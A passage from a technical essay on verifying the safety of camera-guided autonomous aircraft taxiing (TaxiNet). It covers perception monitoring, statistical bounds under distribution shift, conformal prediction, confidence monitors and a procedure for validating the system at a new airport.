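All these gains depend on an analysis done in advance. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive studies of this kind, which conclude that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation, "are so often wrong". The TaxiNet specification shows how easily such an analysis goes wrong. Its model lets an aircraft straighten without moving sideways, and its rules accept a slow drift off the taxiway.

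The following inequality shows how much depends on the model:

P(departure) ≤ P(violation) × P(departure, given a violation) + P(departure, given no violation)

Monitoring perception helps to measure the first term on the right. In the earlier example, 1% of runs contain a violation and 1 in 100 of those ends off the taxiway, so this term is 0.01%. The theorem makes the last term zero in the model. On a real aircraft, the only direct evidence about the last term is the number of runs that had no violation and stayed on the taxiway. After 990 such runs, the bound on it is 0.3%, thirty times the first term. A team with a local specification therefore needs just as many runs as a team without one to bound the rate of departures that happen despite good perception.

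Whole-vehicle monitoring also covers failures that nobody wrote into the specification. TaxiNet's two safety properties concern the aircraft's distance from the centre-line and its heading. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft can satisfy both and still roll into a fuel truck, enter an active runway, or follow the centre-line of the wrong taxiway because its planner chose the wrong route. A count of accidents includes all of these, even if nobody predicted them.

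Interactions with other people are especially hard to specify. A self-driving car that stops in the road because its guard is conservative may be struck from behind, even if its perception was accurate and it followed every rule its designers wrote. Waymo includes these collisions in its crash counts. On a taxiway, an aircraft that halts after a false alarm could force the one behind it to brake hard, and the perception record would show nothing unusual about either aircraft.

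A team can also get early warning without monitoring perception, by recording how close each aircraft came to the taxiway edge. If 1% of runs come within 2 m of the edge and 1 in 100 of those leave the taxiway, the team learns about the danger as quickly as it would from violations of the local specification, and it also finds faults in the steering, the controller and the model. The laser study of 747s in New York took this kind of measurement for human pilots. A team with a limited budget should probably start with this method, because it needs only the reference sensor and a map.

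Accident counts take time to accumulate, and they also depend on which accidents are reported. Waymo has to report even slight contact, while about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police. Its injury comparison therefore includes an uncertain correction for missing reports. Underreporting hardly matters for an aircraft leaving a taxiway, since such an event is hard to overlook.

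### Two runs in which the records disagree

In this invented run, the steering fails. An aircraft rolls along the centre-line at 5 m/s when its nose wheel jams 2° to the right. With 5 m between the front and back wheels, it now follows a circle with a radius of 143 m. Every estimate is exactly right:

| Time after the jam | True and estimated distance from the line | True and estimated heading | Verdict |
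|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.8 m right | 6° right | met |
| 6 s | 3.1 m right | 12° right | met |
| 9 s | 7.0 m right | 18° right | met |
| 9.6 s | 8.0 m right | 19° right | the aircraft leaves the taxiway |

The controller correctly commands a left turn from the moment the estimate calls for one, but the wheel doesn't move. The monitor has checked 96 frames without finding a violation. A whole-vehicle monitor set to raise an alarm at 5 m would have raised it about two seconds before the aircraft left the taxiway.

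In another invented run, an aircraft waits in a queue for two minutes, 3 m to the right of the line and parallel to it. Low sun shines into the camera, and the network estimates that the aircraft is left of the line and pointing straight. The rules forbid this estimate because the controller would turn right, towards the edge. At ten frames a second, the monitor records 1,200 violations. Then a cloud covers the sun, the estimates recover, and the aircraft taxis to the runway without trouble.

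The waiting aircraft had 1,200 violations and the one that left the taxiway had none, so the violation count makes the waiting aircraft look less safe. This is partly because the TaxiNet specification doesn't include speed, so it applies the same limits to a parked aircraft as to a moving one. But the violations are still useful. If the queue had moved a minute earlier, the controller would have steered the aircraft towards the edge, and the team can now retrain the network on low sun before that happens. The team should count the two minutes of violations as one event.

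### Which record answers which question

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Is the network accurate enough for this controller? | Violations in each true state |
| Is a new network better than the old one? | Violation rates under the same rules and conditions |
| How often does the aircraft leave the taxiway? | Departures over all runs |
| Does automatic taxiing cause harm that nobody predicted? | Accidents and near misses of every kind |
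| Does the model behind the specification fit the real aircraft? | Departures in runs without a violation |

A team can answer the question about the model only if it keeps both records for the same runs. One departure without a violation is enough to show that meeting the specification doesn't guarantee safety on the real aircraft, if the reference measurement was correct and had no gaps. From the run with the jammed wheel, the team would learn that it had assumed working steering in its proof, and that it needs a separate monitor to check whether the aircraft turns when the controller commands a turn.

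## Carrying the evidence to new conditions

A reference sensor records the aircraft's position and heading, but not the glare, rain or worn paint that caused a wrong estimate. A violation rate from one airport therefore applies to that airport's mix of conditions and may be far too low for an airport with a different mix.

Suppose 1,000 runs at a cloudy airport contain no violation, and only 50 of them were in low sun. Together the runs give an upper bound of 0.3% on the violation rate per run. The 50 runs in low sun alone give a bound of 5.8%, and the other 950 give 0.32%. At a sunnier airport, where 40% of runs are in low sun, the bound becomes 0.4 × 5.8% + 0.6 × 0.32%, or about 2.5%. This is about eight times the 0.3% bound, and it still assumes that low sun affects the network equally at both airports.

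### What changes and what stays the same

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two kinds of shift. In a control-based shift, a new controller takes the vehicle through different true states, but the chance of each estimate in a given state stays the same. In a deployment shift, those chances change, as they would in fog or on a newly painted taxiway.

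Rates measured separately for each true state should stay valid after a control-based shift, but a rate pooled over all frames does not. If a new controller lets the aircraft drift right more often, the aircraft spends more time in state (2,2), right of centre and pointing right, where TaxiNet makes most of its dangerous errors. The pooled violation rate then rises even though the network is no worse than before. Wide classes weaken this argument slightly, because the error rate can vary within a class. TaxiNet's right-hand class runs from 2.7 m to 8 m, so a controller that keeps the aircraft mostly at 7 m when in that class could produce a different error rate from one that keeps it mostly at 3 m.

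Retraining the network can change how likely it is to produce each estimate in each state, so the team needs to measure those rates again. TaxiNet's local specification stays valid. The team can measure the new rates by replaying stored images that were not used for training, but it needs new runs to support any claim about whole runs.

### Finding the condition behind the errors

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) looked for the conditions in which a version of TaxiNet fails. They ran 500 taxiing simulations with different weather, times of day and starting positions. In each run, the aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centre-line in 10 seconds and stay there. They then trained a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions, to predict failures from the conditions alone.

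The tree raised most of its alarms between noon and 18:00 in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. In heavy cloud, alarms were much rarer during the same hours. A rule based only on the time of day would have needlessly stopped the aircraft on many cloudy afternoons.

With this monitor in place, the aircraft still left the centre-line in many simulations near the markers 1,000 feet down the runway. Black skid marks covered the line there, and the tree had no information about them. Torfah and colleagues added that information, and the new monitor switched to a safe controller once the aircraft had been on skid marks for ten time steps. It switched back to TaxiNet after the marks ended.

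A reference sensor can help a team discover a condition that nobody thought to log. If violations cluster at one position along the runway, whatever the weather, someone should inspect the surface there. The team should therefore store the position along the runway as well as the distance from the line, even though the local specification uses only the distance from the line.

### From counts to a worst-case bound

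Once a team has rates for each true state, it needs to know what they mean for the safety of whole runs and whether they still hold in new conditions. Peper and colleagues connect these two questions in three steps.

The first step builds a model from data by dividing the true states into small tiles and counting how often the network gives each estimate in each tile. A Clopper-Pearson interval then gives a range for the probability of each estimate. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model in which a system moves between states with probabilities known only to within a range.

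The model also has to describe how the vehicle moves. For each pair of tile and estimate, the method calculates the controller's command and the tiles the vehicle could reach next. A tile covers many exact positions, so one command can lead to several tiles, and the model allows any of them.

In the second step, a model checker such as PRISM calculates the lowest probability of a safe run, assuming the most harmful choice of next tile and the most harmful probabilities within the intervals.

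A simplified TaxiNet calculation shows the effect. An aircraft that starts on the centre-line breaks a safety limit within two steps if the network first causes a needless right turn and then gives a forbidden estimate at (2,2). Suppose a team collects 200 independent images in each of the two states:

| Event | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Needless right turn at (1,0) | 58 of 200 | 23% to 36% |
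| Forbidden estimate at (2,2) | 52 of 200 | 20% to 33% |

The observed rates give a probability of 0.29 × 0.26, or 7.5%, that a two-step run is unsafe. Using the upper end of both intervals gives a worst case of about 12%. Under the model, at least 88% of these runs are therefore safe if both intervals contain the true rates, which holds with at least 90% confidence.

A full model has many more intervals, and the confidence has to cover all of them at once. The published algorithm divides the permitted error α among the possible estimates in one tile, but not among the tiles. With 576 independent tiles and exactly 95% confidence in each, the chance that every interval is right would be practically zero. Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, so the real chance is higher, but nobody has calculated it. A team can avoid the problem by also dividing α by the number of tiles,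 which widens the intervals. With nine possible estimates, the upper limit on the probability of an estimate that never occurs among 200 images rises from 2.9% to about 6%.

The algorithm as printed also computes intervals only for estimates that occurred at least once, so a team should add the missing ones.

The vehicle model also has a gap, because the method calculates movement only from the corners of each tile and can miss the most extreme result if the controller changes its command inside the tile. Peper and colleagues compared the model with real trajectories of their test systems, and it covered every trajectory. That is good evidence for those systems, but a new controller would need the same check.

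### Testing whether the old model fits the new site

The third step uses data from the new environment. For each tile, Peper and colleagues start by assuming that every combination of estimate probabilities is equally likely. They update this assumption with the new counts, which gives a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. They then draw random samples from this distribution and calculate the share that falls inside the old intervals, which they call the conformance confidence.

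For the forbidden estimates at (2,2), the old interval is 20% to 33%. The conformance confidence depends on both the new rate and the amount of new data:

| Forbidden estimates at the new site | Rate | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 50 | 26% | 70% |
| 130 of 500 | 26% | over 99% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 13% |

The top row has the same rate as the old site, but 50 images are too few to show that the rate lies inside the interval. A middling score can therefore mean either a changed environment or a small sample, so the team should always report the number of images with the score.

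The old interval has a similar weakness, because its width depends on the number of old images and not on how much change the aircraft can tolerate. With 20,000 images at the old site, the interval would be about 25.4% to 26.6%. A new site with a rate of 30% would then fail the test, although it would pass with the interval from 200 images. The test also rejects improvements. If only 5% of estimates at the new site were forbidden, the conformance confidence would be close to zero, even though the aircraft would be safer than before. Low conformance confidence is therefore a reason to rebuild the model with the new data before deciding whether to stop operations.

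### The nested guarantee

The method gives one guarantee for the old environment E and another for the new environment E′:

- Pr[ Pr(a run in E is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α
- Pr[ Pr(a run in E′ is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

In both, the inner probability is about runs: at least a share 1 − β of them are safe. The outer probability is about what the team knows. In the old environment, it is the chance that the collected data produced intervals containing the true rates. In the new one, it is the team's degree of belief, after seeing the new data, that the old intervals cover the new rates. (The theorem for the new environment names the old system in its printed formula, but its proof is about the new one.)

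For example, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.2 would mean an 80% probability that at least 99% of runs at the new site are safe. It would be wrong to multiply the two numbers and report that 79% of runs are safe, because at least 99% are safe if the old intervals cover the new site, and the method gives no guarantee if they don't.

The old α does not appear in the second guarantee because the safety bound holds for every system inside the intervals. The bound therefore holds at the new site if the intervals cover it, even if they were wrong about the old site.

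### The goal-reaching experiment

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that moves across a square from (0, 0) towards a waypoint at (10, 10). The agent knows its own position but gets a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. A run succeeds if the agent comes within 2 units of the waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The team divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each.

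They then created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimates, and collected 1,000 trajectories in each:

| Environments | Offset | Success rate | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 unshifted | 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 10 shifted | 2.45 to 3.00 | 51% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the range the model allowed, which was 58% to 100%. They excluded offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not label them either way. The experiment therefore shows that the method detects a change that makes about half of all runs fail. It does not show whether the method would detect a drop in the success rate from 100% to 90%, which would be a disaster for an airline.

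The reported score is also weaker than the one in the theorem. The theorem covers what Peper and colleagues call their most conservative method, which uses the tile with the lowest confidence. They reported the median over all tiles instead, because some tiles had too little new data for the lowest score to be reliable. But nearly half the tiles could have a confidence of zero without changing the median much, and the tiles that matter are the few affected by a patch of skid marks.

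Even the lowest score is too high, because the theorem requires every tile to fit at the same time. The method updates each tile separately, so the probability that all of them fit is the product of their scores. If confidence is 99% in each of 576 tiles, the product is 0.3%. A team could reduce this problem by using larger tiles, or by testing only the tiles that an aircraft can reach.

The agent succeeded in all its unshifted runs, but the model's safety bound was only 58%. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a lower bound, but a bound of 58% would be useless for an aircraft. One reason for the gap is that the model contained roughly five times as many possible moves as the real system made, and the model checker always used the worst of them.

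In a separate comparison, reducing the tile size from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, while the conformance confidence fell from 0.46 to 0.41. Two other results with tiles of 0.5 are 58% and 69%, so the guaranteed rate evidently depends on more than tile size. Smaller tiles need more data. Dividing TaxiNet's 16 m of width and 70° of heading into tiles of 0.5 m by 5° gives 448 tiles. At 200 images per tile, a team would need 89,600 images for each condition it covered.

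The other test used the mountain car problem, a standard benchmark in which a weak engine has to push a car up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from noisy camera images. The model guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the top from two starting points. In both, the car was already on the correct slope and moving at or near its top speed, which is much easier than the usual start at rest in the valley. Peper and colleagues name the size of the models as their main limitation.

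### Error bounds for whole runs

Conformal prediction, which Hoxha and colleagues used to calibrate their monitors, avoids estimating a probability for every tile. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to calculate a separate error bound for each region of true states, because a network is often much less accurate in some regions than in others.

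The method needs runs with both true and estimated states, and has four steps:

1. Divide the true states into regions, and give each region i a permitted chance of error αᵢ. These have to add up to the total α.
2. For each run, find the largest error in each region that the vehicle visited.
3. For each region, sort these largest errors from N runs and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − αᵢ), rounded up.
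4. Calculate every position the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within these bounds, and check that none is unsafe.

Taking one number per run makes the whole run a single observation, so related errors in neighbouring frames don't affect the result.

The simplified lane-keeping vehicle from earlier can serve as an example. It had to stay within 2.0 m of the centre of its lane, and its perception contract allowed an error of 1.75 m at the edge. Within 1 m of the centre, the same formula allows at least 5.75 m. Suppose a team records 19 runs, all of which visit both regions, and finds larger errors in the centre because tyre marks cover the paint there. These are the four largest of the 19 values in each region:

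| Region | 16th | 17th | 18th | 19th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m of the centre | 2.2 m | 2.6 m | 3.1 m | 3.8 m |
| From 1 m to 2 m | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 m |

If the team wants 80% reliability and uses one region for everything, the position is 20 × 0.8 = 16. Assuming the largest error in every run occurred near the centre, the bound is 2.2 m. This exceeds 1.75 m, so the team can't show that the vehicle is safe.

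With two regions and 10% for each, the team uses the 18th value in each region. The bounds are 3.1 m near the centre and 1.4 m near the edge, both within what the contract allows. The team can also use the 19th value in each region, which corresponds to 5% each. The bounds are then 3.8 m and 1.6 m, which the contract still allows, and the vehicle stays in its lane with a probability of at least 90%.

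The team has to choose the regions and the split of α before it looks at these 19 runs. Geng and colleagues therefore use an optimisation program to search one set of runs for good regions, then compute the bounds from a separate set.

The stated probability is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the team might have collected, so the real reliability for any single set can be lower. With the largest of 19 values, the average is 95%, but there is a 5% chance that the real figure is below 85%. More calibration runs reduce this uncertainty.

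### What exchangeability requires

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 19 old runs and the new one is equally likely. A new run at the same airport, with the same network and mix of weather, meets this condition. A run at another airport or with a retrained network does not.

Scarbro and Mangal point out that changing the controller can also violate the condition. The vehicle then spends its time in different states, so its largest error per run changes even if the network and weather stay the same. A bound for each region reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a controller that stays in a difficult region for twice as long gives the network more chances to make a large error there.

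Geng and colleagues tested their method on the mountain car and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. They compared it with an existing method that sets a different bound for each time step. The table shows each method's best result, meaning the one with the smallest total size of the set of positions the vehicle might reach. The target was 95% reliability, and the last column shows the share of test runs whose errors stayed within the bounds.

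| Vehicle and method | Total size | Computing time | Test runs within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, by region | 4.36 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Mountain car, by time | 5.51 | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Racing car, by region | 2.456 m² | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| Racing car, by time | 2.469 m² | 196 hours | 94.6% |

The improvement is 21% for the mountain car and only about 0.5% for the racing car. For the racing car, the regional method also guaranteed a distance of about 21 cm from the walls, instead of 20 cm. The number of regions also matters. With only two, the mountain car's result was 9.5 or worse, well behind the older method.

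The mountain car's network was trained on images without blur. Geng and colleagues tested it on blurred images, which they describe as a distribution shift, but they also calculated the bounds from blurred runs. The result shows that a team can find valid bounds for a network in conditions it wasn't trained for, if it collects new data in those conditions. It doesn't show that bounds calculated from clear images would have held for blurred ones.

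### Monitoring the assumptions on ordinary aircraft

These methods require true states, which an aircraft without a reference sensor can't supply, but it can still use the intervals from a test fleet. Scarbro and Mangal propose a shield, a program that blocks unsafe commands. The shield uses the estimates and commands so far to calculate how likely each true state could be under any error rates within the intervals. It permits a command only if the command is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of those rates. In four simulated benchmarks, including TaxiNet, their shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods. The version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The guarantee no longer applies if a new site's error rates lie outside the intervals, and the shield can't detect when they do.

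A confidence monitor estimates the probability that an assumption behind a safety proof currently holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe the idea for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof has six assumptions:

- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers
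- A2: it moves as the model predicts
- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded
- A4: the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline are bounded
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there

Requiring all six at all times would raise too many alarms. When the detector reports no obstacle, A3 and A6 are irrelevant, so safety depends on A1, A2, A4 and A5. When it reports one, A5 is irrelevant and the other five matter. (The printed formula swaps A5 and A6, but the explanation beside it supports this version.)

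A monitor then has to combine the separate probabilities. Suppose that, for a taxiing aircraft, there is 95% confidence that it moves as the model predicts, 90% that its perception errors are within bounds, and 98% that the proof covers its position. If the three are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 84%. If they are not, the combined confidence is still at least 100% − 5% − 10% − 2% = 83%, so a cautious team loses little here by using the lower figure.

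The monitors' probabilities are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that when a monitor gives 90%, its assumption holds 90% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues measure overconfidence separately, because a missed alarm is worse than a false one. If the assumption holds only 80% of the time when the monitor gives 90%, the monitor is overconfident by 10 percentage points. In their case studies of a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

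Low confidence in an assumption predicts an accident only if the model covers most safe behaviour and a broken assumption usually leads to a failure. If a proof relied on a very strict assumption, such as no perception error at all, confidence in that assumption would always be near zero.

Calibration can also fail at a new site. A monitor that was right 90% of the time in dry weather may be right 60% of the time in rain, and the difference wouldn't show in its output. A few aircraft with reference sensors can measure this directly by checking how often each assumption held when the monitor gave a certain confidence. How a vehicle should recover once an assumption fails is still a research question, and it is among the aims of Ruchkin's *CAREER* project, funded by the US National Science Foundation from 2025 to 2030.

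### A procedure for a new site

The old claim should not apply at a new site until the team has evidence from that site. What the team has to redo depends on what has changed:

| Change | Still usable | Needs to be redone |
|---|---|---|
| New airport | Local specification, if the taxiway is at least as wide | Map, rates in each true state, error bounds for runs |
| New season or weather | Local specification and map | Rates and error bounds in the new conditions |
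| Retrained network | Local specification, map, stored images not used for training | Rates in each true state, error bounds for runs |
| Retuned controller | Map, rates in each true state | Local specification, error bounds for runs |

The local specification in the table, like TaxiNet's, doesn't depend on the network's outputs. At a new airport, the team should check the map first, using the parking test described earlier, because a map error would look like a network error.

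**Log the conditions.** For every frame, the team should record:

- date and time, from which it can calculate the sun's height and its direction relative to the camera
- cloud, rain, fog and whether the surface is wet
- position along the taxiway, with notes on skid marks, worn paint and repairs
- speed, camera settings and dirt on the lens
- versions of the network, controller and map

No team can test every combination of conditions. Torfah and colleagues calculated that even a coarse division of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. Showing a violation rate below 1% takes 299 clean passes for each combination, or about 1.8 million passes in total. The team should start with the conditions that have caused errors before, such as clear afternoons and skid marks, and those the old site never had.

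A pilot can deliberately steer the aircraft into each difficult true state by hand while the network produces estimates that don't reach the controller. For TaxiNet, the team should start with (2,2), then visit (2,0) and (1,2), which have the next highest violation rates. It should also visit (0,2) and (2,1), which have no rule in the published specification. Each pass should cover a different stretch of taxiway, and the team should spread the passes over several days, so that they count as separate observations.

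The team should compare each state with the old record and report the worst state as well as the median, with the number of separate passes for each. If the new rates don't fit the old intervals, the team should put the new counts into the model and recalculate the safety bound. Next, the team should do ordinary runs with a pilot ready to take over, to measure how often the aircraft reaches each state and how long its errors last.

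**The team should decide in advance when to withdraw its claim.** Suppose it claims that at most 1% of passes through (2,2) contain a violation. If the true rate were exactly 1%, four or more violations would occur in the first 100 passes only about 2% of the time, so the team can withdraw the claim if it sees a fourth violation in those passes. If it sees fewer, it can keep the claim but has not yet established it. That takes 299 passes without a violation, or 473 with one, and the team should fix the number of passes before it starts.

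The team should also suspend the claim, even without a violation, when the network changes, someone moves the camera or repaints the line, or the log contains a condition outside the tested range. The team can often limit the suspension to that condition. After the first snowfall, for example, the aircraft could keep taxiing automatically on cleared taxiways while a pilot steers on the others and the monitor collects new data.
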